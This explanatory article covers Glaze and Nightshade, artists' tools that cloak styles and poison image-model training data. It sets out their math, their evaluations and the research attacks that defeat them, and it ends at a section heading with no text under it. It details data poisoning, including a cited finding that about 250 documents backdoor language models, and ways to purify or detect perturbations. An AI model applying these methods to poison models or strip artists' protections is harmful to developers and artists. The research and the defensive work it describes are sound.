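# Glaze and Nightshade: artists' technical defenses against AI training, and their limits

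## 2022 to 2023: how AI copies an artist's style, and how Glaze tries to prevent it

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs that make small changes to digital images, so that an AI model trained on those images learns the wrong thing. Both come from the SAND Lab, a computer security group that Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng lead at the University of Chicago. Artists use Glaze, which came out in March 2023, to keep a model from copying their style. Nightshade, which followed in early 2024, is meant to damage models whose developers train on images without consent.

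Both programs exploit the way image models learn. A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Developers train it on enormous numbers of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. Stable Diffusion uses the method described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A *feature extractor* compresses each picture into a list of numbers, its features, which preserve what the picture shows and how it looks but drop detail too fine for people to notice. In training, the developers add random noise to the features, and the model learns to remove it with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it with the user's prompt as a guide, and a decoder turns the resulting features into a picture. The result of this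 general training is a *base model*.

A base model can imitate a famous painter when a user puts the painter's name in the prompt. To imitate most other artists, a copyist needs *fine-tuning*, which is further training of the base model on a small set of images. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the program, reports that fine-tuning needs as few as 20 works by one artist and takes under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The paper uses the term *style mimicry* for making new pictures in a particular artist's style this way without consent.

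The first well-known victim was Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles. In 2022 Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations and released the model publicly online, with her name as the word that triggers the style. Kalu told Baio (2022, *Invasive Diffusion*) that the training took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. Mengert called the result invasive. She would have refused permission, and she couldn't have given it for some of the pictures because clients such as Disney owned them. She also thought the model reproduced her colors and brush textures but failed to capture her characters, which made it worse that her name was on it.

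In 2020, the SAND Lab released Fawkes, a program that alters personal photos so that a face recognition model trained on them fails to recognize the person. Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator, wrote to ask whether Fawkes could protect her art too. Zhao recalled in the University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* that his first reaction was "Why does art need protection?" Fawkes could not protect art, but Van Deun told the lab about an online town hall that artists were holding on generative AI, and Zhao joined and offered to help. Glaze came out four months later, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025).

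While building Glaze, the lab surveyed 1,156 artists. 97% expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security, and 88% expected it to discourage new students. Nearly all of them posted work online, and 53% of those who did expected to post less or had already cut back, although many thought this would hurt their careers. The lab recruited through professional artists' own networks, including groups that were campaigning against AI art, so the figures probably overstate how worried artists in general were. But the respondents were the kind of artists who would use Glaze, and they could not easily stop showing their work.

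### How Glaze computes a cloak

Glaze adds a *perturbation* to an image, a small, computed change to the pixels that alters the model's features far more than it alters what a person sees. The lab calls this perturbation a *cloak*. Image models have a long-known weakness to such changes, even when people barely notice them, and attackers normally use it to make a model fail. Zhao told TechCrunch that Glaze is technically "an attack, not a defence".

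Glaze has to target an artwork's style and leave the rest alone, which is difficult because nobody has a mathematical definition of style. Color matters most in impressionism and shape in cubism, and one painter's style can vary from picture to picture. Glaze gets around this by using an image model to make a second version of the artwork in a different style, then using that version as a guide.

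Glaze first chooses a target style. It runs the artist's works through the feature extractor and averages the results to get a point representing the artist's style. It does the same with a few pictures for each candidate style; the experiments used 1,119 candidates from WikiArt, a collection of paintings labeled by artist and genre. It then ranks the candidates by distance from the artist, keeps those between the 50th and 75th percentile, and picks one at random. A nearer target might not protect the artist, because customers might not notice the difference if imitations of an impressionist came out as Fauvism. The upper limit presumably keeps the target within reach of a small perturbation. Artists get the best protection if they keep the same target for all their work, because every cloaked image then pushes the model in the same direction.

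The next step is style transfer, an existing technique that repaints a picture in another style while keeping its subject and layout. Stable Diffusion can itself repaint a portrait in Van Gogh's style when given the portrait and an instruction such as "an oil painting by Van Gogh". Because the two versions share their content, most of the difference between their features comes from style.

The last step is to find a cloak that moves the original's features toward those of the repainted copy. Shan and colleagues write this as a minimization:

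$$\min_{\delta_x}\; \lVert \Phi(\Omega(x,T)) - \Phi(x+\delta_x) \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha \cdot \max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta_x) - p,\; 0\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original artwork and $\delta_x$ is the cloak, the amounts added to its pixels, so $x+\delta_x$ is the image the artist posts. $T$ is the target style, and $\Omega(x,T)$ is the copy repainted in that style. $\Phi$ is the feature extractor. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the copy and those of the cloaked image, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. The smaller this distance is, the more the cloaked image resembles the target style in the model's features.

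On its own, that term would favor a cloak that repainted the picture, so the second term penalizes visible change. LPIPS measures how different the cloaked image looks from the original, $p$ is the perturbation budget (the amount of visible change allowed), and $\alpha$ sets how heavily any excess is penalized.

With the budget at 0.05, a cloak with an LPIPS of 0.04 incurs no penalty, because the difference is −0.01 and the larger of −0.01 and 0 is 0. Only the feature distance then counts toward the total. At an LPIPS of 0.07, the excess is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.02 times $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 100, the penalty would add 2 to the total, so the more visible cloak would be better only if it reduced the feature distance by more than 2. The budget is therefore a soft limit, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it stricter.

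*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS. Comparing two images pixel by pixel is a poor way to predict what people notice. For example, blurring a photo changes the pixel values little, but people can easily see it. LPIPS instead compares how an image-recognition network responds to each image. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments, mostly by showing people a small patch of an image with two distorted versions and asking which was closer to the original. The network-based measures matched these judgments much better than the older formulas did.

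In the lab's tests, the program improved each cloak over 500 small adjustments, which took a little over a minute on a good graphics card and about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. The release version could be much slower. Thacker (2023) reported at launch, in *Glaze protects artists’ images from ‘unethical AI models’*, that the highest quality setting took about an hour per image on a laptop.

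A copyist who downloads the cloaked works and fine-tunes a model on them has little reason to be suspicious, because the pictures look almost right and automatic captioning software still describes their content correctly. But the model learns to link the artist's name with features between the artist's style and the target style. Zhao told TechCrunch that he expected the usual result to be a hybrid of the two.

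### Why face cloaks did not work on art

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) had used nearly the same method on photos of faces. It moved the features of a person's photos toward those of someone else's face, within a limit on visible change, and reported that this protected people more than 95% of the time. The lab adapted this method to art by replacing the face recognition model with an image generator's feature extractor and the other face with another artist's painting, keeping the same LPIPS budget as Glaze. Artists rated the protection successful only 41% of the time, and two other cloaking systems, LowKey and PhotoGuard, did worse.

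Shan and colleagues explain this by what each model's features contain. A face recognition model only has to tell people apart, so its features mostly describe identity, and a small perturbation can have a large effect on them. An image generator has to rebuild the whole picture from its features, so they also describe the objects, their positions and the colors. Suppose the artwork is a portrait and the target is another artist's landscape. A Fawkes-style cloak then uses much of the change it is allowed to make on shifting the face toward hills and sky, which does not hide the brushwork. Glaze's target is a repainted copy of the same portrait, so the allowed change goes toward altering the style.

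In another respect, art is easier to protect than faces. A face recognition model outputs a name, so a cloak that shifts the features partway fails if the name is still correct. With an image generator, any shift in the features changes the picture, and a slightly wrong style may already be useless to someone who wants a convincing imitation. This argument was much of the reason the lab was confident that Glaze would still be useful if it partly failed. But it depends on how demanding the copyist is, and someone who wants only a rough approximation may be content with an imperfect blend of styles.

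### The 2023 evaluation

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze mainly on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the newest version at the end of 2022. Four living artists each supplied 26 to 34 pieces that were absent from the public training sets the researchers checked. The researchers also used works by 195 historical artists from WikiArt. For each artist, they captioned the works automatically, added the artist's name to every caption, fine-tuned the model on 80% of the works, and generated new pictures from the captions of the rest.

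Artists judged the results for 13 of the 199 artists, the four living ones and nine of the historical ones. For each rating, a judge compared four originals with four imitations and scored the protection on a five-point scale. About 5% of ratings were "successful" or "very successful" without Glaze, compared with about 93% with Glaze at a budget of 0.05. In an automatic check on all 199 artists, the imitations were classified outside the artist's genre 96% of the time with cloaks and about 2% without.

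That is a very large effect, and the 5% baseline shows that the judges were not rating every image as protected. It is less clear what their ratings measured, because they counted an imitation as a failure if it was in the wrong style or if it was simply bad. On a weaker model, DALL·E-mega, about 30% of ratings reported successful protection even without a cloak, because the model drew poorly. A bad copy may be enough protection for an artist who fears losing commissions to a convincing one. But Mengert's complaint was partly about a model that copied her badly under her own name, and the Glaze Project's website lists low-quality imitations among the harms of mimicry because they dilute an artist's reputation.

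Protection held up under less favorable conditions. The success rate stayed above 90% when the cloak came from a different feature extractor than the copyist's, and was about 92% against Scenario.gg, a commercial service that trained style models on users' uploads by a method the lab did not know. When only a quarter of the artist's works in the training set had cloaks, 87% of ratings still called the protection successful. This result matters most in practice, because nearly every working artist already had unprotected images online. More than 40% of the surveyed artists with work online expected to add more than 25% to their existing number of pieces each year. An artist with 100 uncloaked works online who posts 25 cloaked ones in a year would have cloaks on 20% of the total, close to the 25% tested.

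Cloaking visibly damages the art. At a budget of 0.05, 92% of the surveyed artists would post the cloaked version instead of the original. At 0.2, where anyone can see the changes, 33% would. The higher budget raised rated protection only from 93% to 96%, so 0.05 looks like the sensible choice. That a third of the artists would still accept the stronger setting suggests they felt seriously threatened. Many were already used to degrading their own images, and over 80% said they posted work with watermarks or at reduced resolution.

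The lab also attacked its own tool, assuming that the copyist knows how Glaze works. Adding random noise to the cloaked images, or compressing them heavily, weakened the cloak but spoiled the imitations at about the same rate. Cleaning up the spoiled imitations with denoising or upscaling software helped the copyist somewhat, but protection stayed above 85%. A detector meant to pick out cloaked images, so that the copyist could discard them, missed almost half. Generating 100 pictures and keeping the best one rarely produced a good imitation.

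The most serious test was robust training, which had already defeated Fawkes. The copyist runs Glaze on many paintings and retrains the feature extractor until it gives the same features for a painting with and without the cloak. This reduced the shift toward the target style, but the retrained model produced worse images, and protection stayed above 88%.

These results are good, but they cover only the attacks that Glaze's makers chose, and they depend on how well the makers carried out those attacks. Later independent tests contradicted the results. For example, *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness* found significant vulnerabilities in version 2.1.

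### The limits its makers stated

The lab acknowledged that Glaze cannot protect pictures that copyists have already downloaded. An established artist with a stable style and hundreds of old works in circulation could therefore be copied from those alone. Shan and colleagues could only refer such artists to the opt-out and removal options of art-sharing sites.

Some styles are also hard to cloak. Zhao told TechCrunch that an architectural sketch with clean lines on white paper has few places to hide a perturbation, while a textured oil painting has plenty. According to Thacker, the developers warned at launch that the cloak was easier to remove from smooth-surfaced work, such as character design and animation art, and that such work needed stronger settings. This weakness affected Mengert's own field, character design. Version 1.0, released in June 2023, made Glaze's changes less visible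 and improved results on flat color.

The Glaze Project now says that the program has less effect, or none, on styles that base models already know, such as Van Gogh's. Yet the evaluation's reported protection rate was about 93% for historical artists as famous as he is. The results probably differ because every copyist in the experiment fine-tuned a model on cloaked pictures, which pulled it away from what it had learned before. Someone who wants a fake Van Gogh can use his name in a prompt without fine-tuning the model.

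Glaze's most serious limit is that an artist has to commit to a perturbation on the day of posting and cannot change copies that others have saved. Anyone with a copy can wait for a better model or a better removal method. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues had already shown this problem with Fawkes in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). The July 2020 version of Fawkes no longer worked against MagFace, a face recognition model published in March 2021 whose developers did not need to know that Fawkes existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that this was not an arms race, because each new attack on the cloaks also works on every picture collected before it, and that people who wanted protection from face recognition should press for laws.

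Glaze's developers accepted much of this. They wrote that they were "under no illusion" that it would last, and presented it as help for artists until courts and legislators caught up. They also kept the source code closed to make tailored attacks harder. Zhao hoped that removing cloaks image by image would cost more than most copyists would spend, even if well-funded companies could afford it. He did not know how long that would hold, but told TechCrunch that researchers had needed a year or sometimes more to break new defenses in the past.

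## 2023 to 2024: how Nightshade poisons a model's training data

Nightshade targets the base model, whereas Glaze targets fine-tuning, where cloaked images can make up much of the small set a copyist uses. Developers train a base model on hundreds of millions of images, so even if thousands of artists altered everything they posted, their work would be a tiny fraction of the total. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argued in *Nightshade* that base models were still highly vulnerable to poisoning, although they had looked safe because earlier attacks typically needed to control close to 20% of the training data.

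A *poison image* is an image altered so that training on it teaches a model a false link between a word and a picture. For example, a person might see a dog in an image captioned "a dog on a beach", but the image's features are close to those of a cat. A model trained on enough of these images draws cats when users ask for dogs. The word or phrase under attack, here "dog", is the *concept*.

Nightshade does not hide an artist's style. When the lab released the program on January 18, 2024, the University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) advised artists at risk of mimicry not to post images treated with Nightshade alone. Nightshade is meant to help artists indirectly, by making it riskier for developers to take images without consent. It also affects only future training. Shawn Shan, the lead author, confirmed to Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, that a poison image works only if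 a developer collects it after the artist has posted it.

### Why a small number of images could be enough

A base model's training set is huge, but few of its images relate to any one concept. Of the 600 million images that Shan and colleagues examined, about 624,000 (0.104%) were related to "dragon". The model learns very little about dragons from the rest, so an attack on "dragon" competes mainly with those 624,000 images.

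That is still a large number of dragon images, so each poison image has to affect the model more than a clean one does. Clean images of a concept vary. Dragons, for example, can be green or red, and they appear in oil paintings, on book covers and as plastic toys. Each image changes the model slightly during training, and because clean images differ so much, their changes partly cancel out. If the poison images all have the features of nearly the same cat, their changes add up, so a small number of them can outweigh a much larger number of clean images.

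### How Nightshade makes a poison image

The simplest way to poison training data is to give images the wrong captions. Shan's example to Keegan was a picture of a cat posted with the description "a picture of a dog". This works if there are enough of these pictures, but people and software can easily spot the mismatch and remove them. Nightshade produces images whose captions look correct.

Nightshade first selects captions whose overall meaning is close to the target concept, such as "dog", because a caption about a dog, a child and a sunset would spread the poison's effect over several words. It then uses an image generator to make pictures of an unrelated concept, such as a cat, from a plain prompt. It uses generated pictures for these *anchor* images because a plain prompt gives similar results each time, while photographs of cats from the web would vary as much as the clean pictures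 of dogs do.

In the last step, Nightshade computes a perturbation for each real picture of a dog to move the picture's features as close as possible to those of an anchor image, within a limit on visible change. Glaze does nearly the same calculation, but Nightshade's anchor image shows a different subject, so the perturbation changes the subject in the model's features and not just the style.

In the released program, the artist enters a single tag that names the image's main subject. University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* explains that the attack is strongest when all images of one concept point to the same false target, such as when every altered car looks like a cow to the model. It also recommends putting the tag in the caption or alt text, and warns artists not to announce that an image contains Nightshade, because developers could then filter it out. Artists can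 choose a lower intensity to reduce visible damage, but this weakens the poison.

The alt text may matter less now than it did in 2024. *Lens* (2026) describes an image model trained on about 800 million images with newly written, detailed captions, because captions from the web are often short and sometimes wrong. Rewriting captions should remove most plain mislabeling, since captioning software would label a picture of a cat "cat". It should do less against Nightshade as long as the software labels the altered picture "dog", as people would. If the perturbation caused the software to write "cat" instead, the new caption would match the image's features and the poison would be mostly harmless.

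### What the experiments found

Shan and colleagues attacked four models. They trained one from scratch on 1 million images. For the other three, they took pretrained models, including SDXL (then the newest version of Stable Diffusion), and trained them further on 100,000 new images.

About 100 Nightshade images per concept were enough to make the updated models draw the wrong thing. Similar success with mislabeled images, which are easier to spot, took 500 to 1,000. Nightshade images made using one model's feature extractor also worked on the other models. This matters because artists don't know which model will train on their pictures, and most commercial developers keep their feature extractors secret.

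The damage spread to related words. Poisoning "dog" also corrupted pictures of puppies and huskies, and poisoning "fantasy art" affected prompts for dragons. Image models turn a prompt into numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a false link learned for one word partly carries over to related words. A developer therefore could not solve the problem by blocking the poisoned word.

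### How many poison images a large model would need

The figure of 100 is easy to misread, because it comes from updates of a fixed, modest size. The model trained from scratch gives a better idea of how the number grows. There, an attack needed poison equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. The attacked concepts had 2,260 such images on average, so this was about 45 poison images:

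$$0.02 \times 2{,}260 \approx 45$$

If the same 2% held for a model trained from scratch on 600 million images, poisoning "dragon" would take

$$0.02 \times 624{,}000 \approx 12{,}500$$

images, all altered toward the same false target. This is an extrapolation, and a long one: the number of clean images is about 276 times the number in the experiment. On 800 million images with the same share of dragons, the estimate rises to about 16,600. A large group of artists could produce that many, but it is a much harder task than the figure of 100 suggests.

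The updated models had already trained on far more clean data, about 986,000 images per attacked concept on average. By the 2% rule, poisoning them should have taken nearly 20,000 poison images, but it took 100. This is probably because an update trains the model only on the new images. The earlier images shaped the model's starting point, but they are no longer in the training data to offset the poison.

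This setup favored the attack, as a rough calculation shows. Clean pictures of the concept made up 986,000 of the 600 million images, or about 0.16%. If the new images had the same mix, an update of 100,000 would include about 164 clean pictures of the concept, and 100 poison images would be more than a third of the update's training examples for it. An update of 10 million images would include about 16,400 clean pictures, and 100 poison images would equal only 0.6% of that number. That is below the 2% needed even when the model had no earlier training to overcome. The experiments show that updates are a weak point, but a developer can protect a concept somewhat by making the update larger.

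Research on language models suggests that the number of poison samples may matter more than their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, to produce gibberish whenever a chosen trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 poison documents but worked with 250 at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) found something similar for a model that matches images with text. At a fixed percentage of poison, the attack began to work once the dataset was large enough to contain sufficient poison samples.

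This finding probably doesn't apply to most Nightshade attacks. A trigger phrase that occurs almost nowhere else has no clean examples to counteract the poisoned ones, whereas "dog" has hundreds of thousands. The finding may apply better to very rare concepts, such as the name of a little-known character, because they have few clean examples.

### Poisoning many concepts at once

Shan and colleagues also poisoned 250 concepts in a single SDXL model, using 100 images for each. The model stopped producing meaningful pictures, even for prompts unrelated to the poisoned words. This is the paper's most alarming result, and the one that depends most on the amount of poison. The attack used 25,000 poison images, at least a fifth of an update of 100,000 images. An appendix puts the update at 50,000, which would make the share larger. No group of artists controls close to that share of the images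 a large developer collects.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, a follow-up from the same lab, looked for the cause. They define a measure called alignment difficulty, which estimates how hard a set of captioned images is to learn:

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i} D(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k} \big|\, D_{\mathrm{img}}(x_i,x_k) - D_{\mathrm{txt}}(y_i,y_k) \,\big|$$

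Here $N$ is the number of images, $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ is its caption. $D$ is a distance that measures how poorly an image fits a caption, calculated with CLIP, a separate model trained to match the two. The first term averages this distance over the whole set. The second compares every pair of examples and grows when two images are similar but their captions aren't, or the reverse. All distances range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$, the weight on the first term, is 0.8.

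The measure helps explain why poisoning one concept works so well. In one test, Ding and colleagues mixed 200 poison images into a set of 20,000, and the model learned to draw a chandelier when asked for a bird. The poison was 1% of the set, and each image could raise the misfit by at most 1, so the measure's first term could rise by at most 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. The clean images scored 0.441, so the poisoned set was hardly more difficult than a clean one, and the model could learn the false link about as easily as a true one.

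With hundreds of poisoned concepts, the false links begin to conflict. Birds appear as chandeliers, apples as hats, and other words become linked to pictures that already go with different words. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model can no longer learn all these links and instead averages them, producing incoherent images. They tested this by further training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 images, with only 40 poison images per concept. They counted a generated picture as usable if it matched its prompt and scored well on an automatic test of visual quality.

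| Concepts poisoned | Poison as a share of the training images | Usable pictures with perturbed poison | Usable pictures with mislabeled poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| 100 | 8% | 66% | 58% |
| 250 | 20% | 55% | 42% |
| 500 | 40% | 47% | 36% |

Perturbed images like Nightshade's did less general damage than plain mislabeling at every level, the reverse of the result for single concepts. Clean and poisoned concepts suffered about equally. Besides updated models, the collapse affected one trained from scratch on 150,000 images, in which mislabeled poison for 500 concepts cut the share of usable pictures from 73% to 48%. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), which tries to plant many hidden triggers in one image model without ruining it, treats the collapse as a known obstacle.

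The collapse is better established than its explanation. Ding and colleagues prove that alignment difficulty can rise with the number of poisoned concepts, in a simplified setting where clean concepts don't overlap, but they only conjecture that this causes the collapse. Their numbers don't fit the conjecture perfectly. Perturbed poison for 500 concepts had a difficulty score of 0.465 and left 47% of pictures usable, while mislabeled poison for 100 concepts had a slightly higher score, 0.470, but left 58% usable. In the table, the total share of poison also rises with the number of concepts, so some of the damage may come simply from training on so much bad data.

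### Whether developers could filter out the poison

Shan and colleagues tried several ways to find poison images before training. One discarded images that were unusually hard for a clean model to learn, since poison conflicts with the model's earlier training. Another checked how well each image matched its caption, which can catch mislabeled images but works poorly when a poison image still looks like what its caption describes. These filters missed too much of the poison or threw out too many good images, because web data is already full of odd pictures and bad captions.

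The authors considered the loss of good images a serious problem for developers. Later evidence suggests the problem may be smaller than they assumed. *i1* (2026) reports that cutting a training set from 88.1 million different images to 4.4 million, and repeating those more often, made an image model only slightly worse. But that experiment removed images at random, whereas a poison filter removes unusual ones, which may be the images a model most needs to learn rare subjects.

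Shan told Keegan that companies might find ways to filter out Nightshade images, but that artists would partly win even then, because their work would stay out of the training data. The lab tested Nightshade against general-purpose filters. LightShed, a detector that other researchers later built specifically for such perturbations, did far better than those filters. Ding and colleagues found that standard defenses neither prevented the collapse nor efficiently repaired a collapsed model, and concluded that the practical remedy for developers who miss the poison was to return to a copy of the model saved before the attack.

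## 2023 to 2026: how researchers defeated the protections

Outsiders began attacking Glaze almost as soon as they could download it. One early attempt came from Spawning, which runs a rival scheme for opting images out of AI training. *We tested Glaze art cloaking* reports that the attempt took Spawning's staff less than an hour. They cloaked eight paintings by Salvador Dalí, removed the cloaks, and fine-tuned one model on the cloaked versions and another on the versions with the cloaks removed. But they judged the results by eye and thought even the model trained on cloaked paintings conveyed Dalí's style, so the test doesn't show how much removing the cloaks helped.

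Most of the more careful attacks since then use *purification*, which means processing a protected image to remove its perturbation before training on it.

### IMPRESS and the lab's rebuttal

*IMPRESS* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploited a side effect of cloaking. An image model can turn an ordinary picture into features and back with almost no change, but a cloaked picture changes more because the cloak has moved its features toward another style, and the model redraws the picture from those features. IMPRESS adjusts the cloaked picture until it comes through this process almost unchanged. It also keeps the picture close to the version the artist posted, since Glaze limits visible change and the original must therefore be similar.

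To measure the effect, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on paintings and checked whether an automatic classifier ranked the artist's genre in its top three out of 39 for the copies the models produced. It did so for 90.8% of copies made from clean paintings, 42.5% of those made from cloaked paintings, and 87.0% of those made from cloaked paintings purified with IMPRESS. On a second classifier, cruder methods such as compressing or resizing the cloaked paintings raised the rate from 43% to about 68%, while IMPRESS raised it to 82%. Glaze's code is closed, so Cao and colleagues ran these tests on a version they rebuilt from the Glaze paper.

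The researchers also tried to strengthen Glaze by computing cloaks that would survive the round trip. With moderate weight on this goal, purification still restored the match to 81.9%. With a very large weight, copies matched 77.1% of the time even without purification, so the cloak had mostly stopped working. The goals conflict because Glaze works by making the model represent the picture inaccurately, but a faithful round trip requires an accurate representation.

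The Glaze team ran the IMPRESS code and disputed its reported results in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They pointed out that the original tests focused on painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the base model could already imitate. When they tested the method on work by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the copies contained obvious artifacts. Copies of two historical painters with smooth surfaces had obvious artifacts too, and purification blurred even paintings that had no cloak.

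They also rejected the automatic classifier, because it would still label a badly drawn cubist picture as cubist. The lab had used a similar check in its own 2023 evaluation of Glaze, where Shan and colleagues noted that it could not detect poor quality. The flaw matters more for IMPRESS, because counting ruined copies as good ones exaggerates an attack's success, whereas in the Glaze evaluation it would have understated the protection. But the rebuttal relied on a few example pictures and no ratings, so it didn't settle the question either.

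### Comparing copies side by side

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) used human judges to test Glaze 1.1.1 and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Like Glaze, Mist targets the feature extractor, while Anti-DreamBooth targets the part of the model that removes noise. They chose five historical artists and five contemporary ones whom the base model was unlikely to know well. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected works and generated pictures of ten subjects.

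Researchers tried four ways around the protections. One only adds random noise to the protected images. DiffPure and what they call noisy upscaling add noise and then use an image model to remove the noise. IMPRESS++ is their improved version of IMPRESS. These are *adaptive attacks*, meaning the attacker designs or chooses them knowing which defense is in use.

Adding noise works because a perturbation is small and precisely computed, so random noise disrupts it while leaving the large shapes and colors visible. The lab's 2023 tests had found that noise alone also spoils the imitations, but an image model trained to repair noisy pictures can fill in the lost detail using general patterns it learned in training. Noisy upscaling was the most effective of the four methods, though it differs only slightly from a combination that the lab had tested with little success.

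In each comparison, a judge saw a copy made from protected art next to one made from unprotected art and chose the better one. The score for an artist is the share of votes that went to the copy from protected art:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{10 \cdot 5} \sum_{\text{subjects}} \; \sum_{\text{judges}} \mathbb{1}[\text{copy from protected art preferred}]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the judge preferred the copy from protected art and 0 otherwise. With ten subjects and five judges for each, there are 50 votes, so if 20 go to the copies from protected art, the score is 40%. A score of 50% means judges had no overall preference, so the protection had no detectable effect, and a score near 0% means it worked very well. Judges answered one question about style and another about image quality, and Hönig and colleagues averaged the two scores.

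With noisy upscaling, the median score was above 40% for each of the three tools. Judges still slightly preferred copies from unprotected art. The method worked about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%), which answers the main objection to IMPRESS.

Hönig and colleagues also scored a copyist who tries all four methods and keeps the best result for each picture. This copyist did better than one working from unprotected art, but the comparison is uneven because the second copyist got only one attempt per picture. If each method independently had an even chance of beating that attempt, at least one of the four would do so about 94% of the time.

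### Why the results differ from Glaze's own

The most damaging result for Glaze came without any attack, when Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned a model on cloaked images. Judges preferred its pictures to those from a model trained on unprotected art 30% of the time. The researchers calculated that the Glaze paper's results implied at most 10%. They read the paper as reporting that copies from cloaked art succeeded 6% of the time and copies from unprotected art failed 4% of the time. Judges should prefer the copy from cloaked art only if it succeeds or the other copy fails, so the maximum is the sum of the two figures.

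Part of the gap comes from the training script. Hönig and colleagues used a popular script not designed to defeat Glaze, and found early on that protection was much weaker than the lab had reported. When they compared scripts with the Glaze team, they found only small differences in the software library, model and settings. The difference in scripts is a weak defense of Glaze, because artists can't control which script a copyist uses.

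The judges in the two studies also had different tasks. The lab's judges looked at originals and imitations and rated whether the protection had succeeded. Hönig and colleagues' judges chose between two copies, so a poor copy could win if the other was just as poor. The calculated maximum of 10% allows for this, but only if both groups of judges would have applied the same standards.

The judges in Hönig and colleagues' study may have missed differences that artists would see. The lab that made Glaze asked artists to judge, while Hönig and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, because most artists they contacted were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools. Judges who can't see a difference choose at random, which moves the score toward 50% and makes protection look weaker than it is. Hönig and colleagues screened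 out low-quality answers, and a few artists agreed that the attacks had worked on their own styles. The researchers also argued that ordinary people's opinions matter because they may buy the art. That is reasonable for prints or cheap commissions, but less so for an art director who hires illustrators.

### Glaze 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2

The lab released Glaze 2.0 after the user study had ended. In a smaller check based on example images, Hönig and colleagues found that its changes to images were more visible than the earlier version's and that noisy upscaling still gave almost perfect imitations. They sent their results to the lab before publishing.

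The Glaze Project confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on 2.0, but said the method destroys the art along with the cloak, especially in faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures. The project first tested its own version of the attack, and later acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better images.

According to the lab, noisy upscaling works best against art with clear colors and smooth surfaces, particularly anime and cartoon styles that base models already know. The lab had found that IMPRESS, by contrast, did badly on smooth surfaces. A copyist can try both methods, so resistance to one of them doesn't make a style safe.

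*BridgePure* (2024) weakens the lab's point about texture. The method learns to remove a protection by training on a limited number of image pairs, each showing the same picture with and without it. In example paintings, it removed the perturbations of both Glaze and Mist while keeping sharp brushstrokes that a competing method smoothed away. When a protection tool is free, anyone can make these pairs by running it on their own pictures.

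The lab released Glaze 2.1 with what it called "short term tweaks" against noisy upscaling. Hönig and colleagues accepted that 2.1 protects against the specific attacks they had described, but warned that new attacks could adapt to it. The lab said that protection was stronger than before but varied considerably between styles and artists. The current version is 2.2. Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* lists support for newer Nvidia graphics cards as the new feature and mentions no change to the protection.

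### LightShed and the detection of poison images

Unlike the attacks described above, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) also detects which images carry a perturbation. Detection matters most for Nightshade, because a developer with hundreds of millions of images would not want to process all of them to remove a few thousand poisoned ones.

Because the protection tools are public, LightShed's developers could run them on ordinary images and train a neural network on the results together with clean images. The network learned to ignore what a picture shows and output only the perturbation. LightShed flags an image if the information in this output exceeds a threshold. Subtracting the output from the image removes the perturbation. In Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*, Foerster said that the changes look different from image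 to image, but "it's still the same process that is applied."

In the test, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged none of the clean ones, far better than the general-purpose filters that Nightshade's makers had tried. If it misses 2 poison images in 10,000, artists would have to post about 62.5 million for 12,500 to get through, which might be enough to poison "dragon" in a large model. LightShed might miss more images that have been resized or recompressed on the web, but its miss rate would have to be far higher before artists could supply enough poison.

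Foerster and colleagues told the toolmakers about their results, and the University of Cambridge presented the work as a call for better defenses. According to the LightShed project page, the researchers share the code only on request and only for research. That may slow copyists, but a well-funded developer could build something similar from the published method.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) investigated why such perturbations are so easy to detect. It found that the changes Glaze and Nightshade make have low entropy, meaning that they are regular and fairly predictable, and that they follow the picture's content. This probably helps to hide them from people, but it also gives a detector a consistent pattern to learn. LightShed's developers told Fast Company Middle East that making the changes more random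 could avoid this, but might make the picture unrecognizable.

Martin and colleagues also found that using two protections one after the other makes the pattern easier to detect. This is a problem for artists who added Glaze because the lab advised them not to rely on Nightshade alone.

### Whether detection keeps an image out of training

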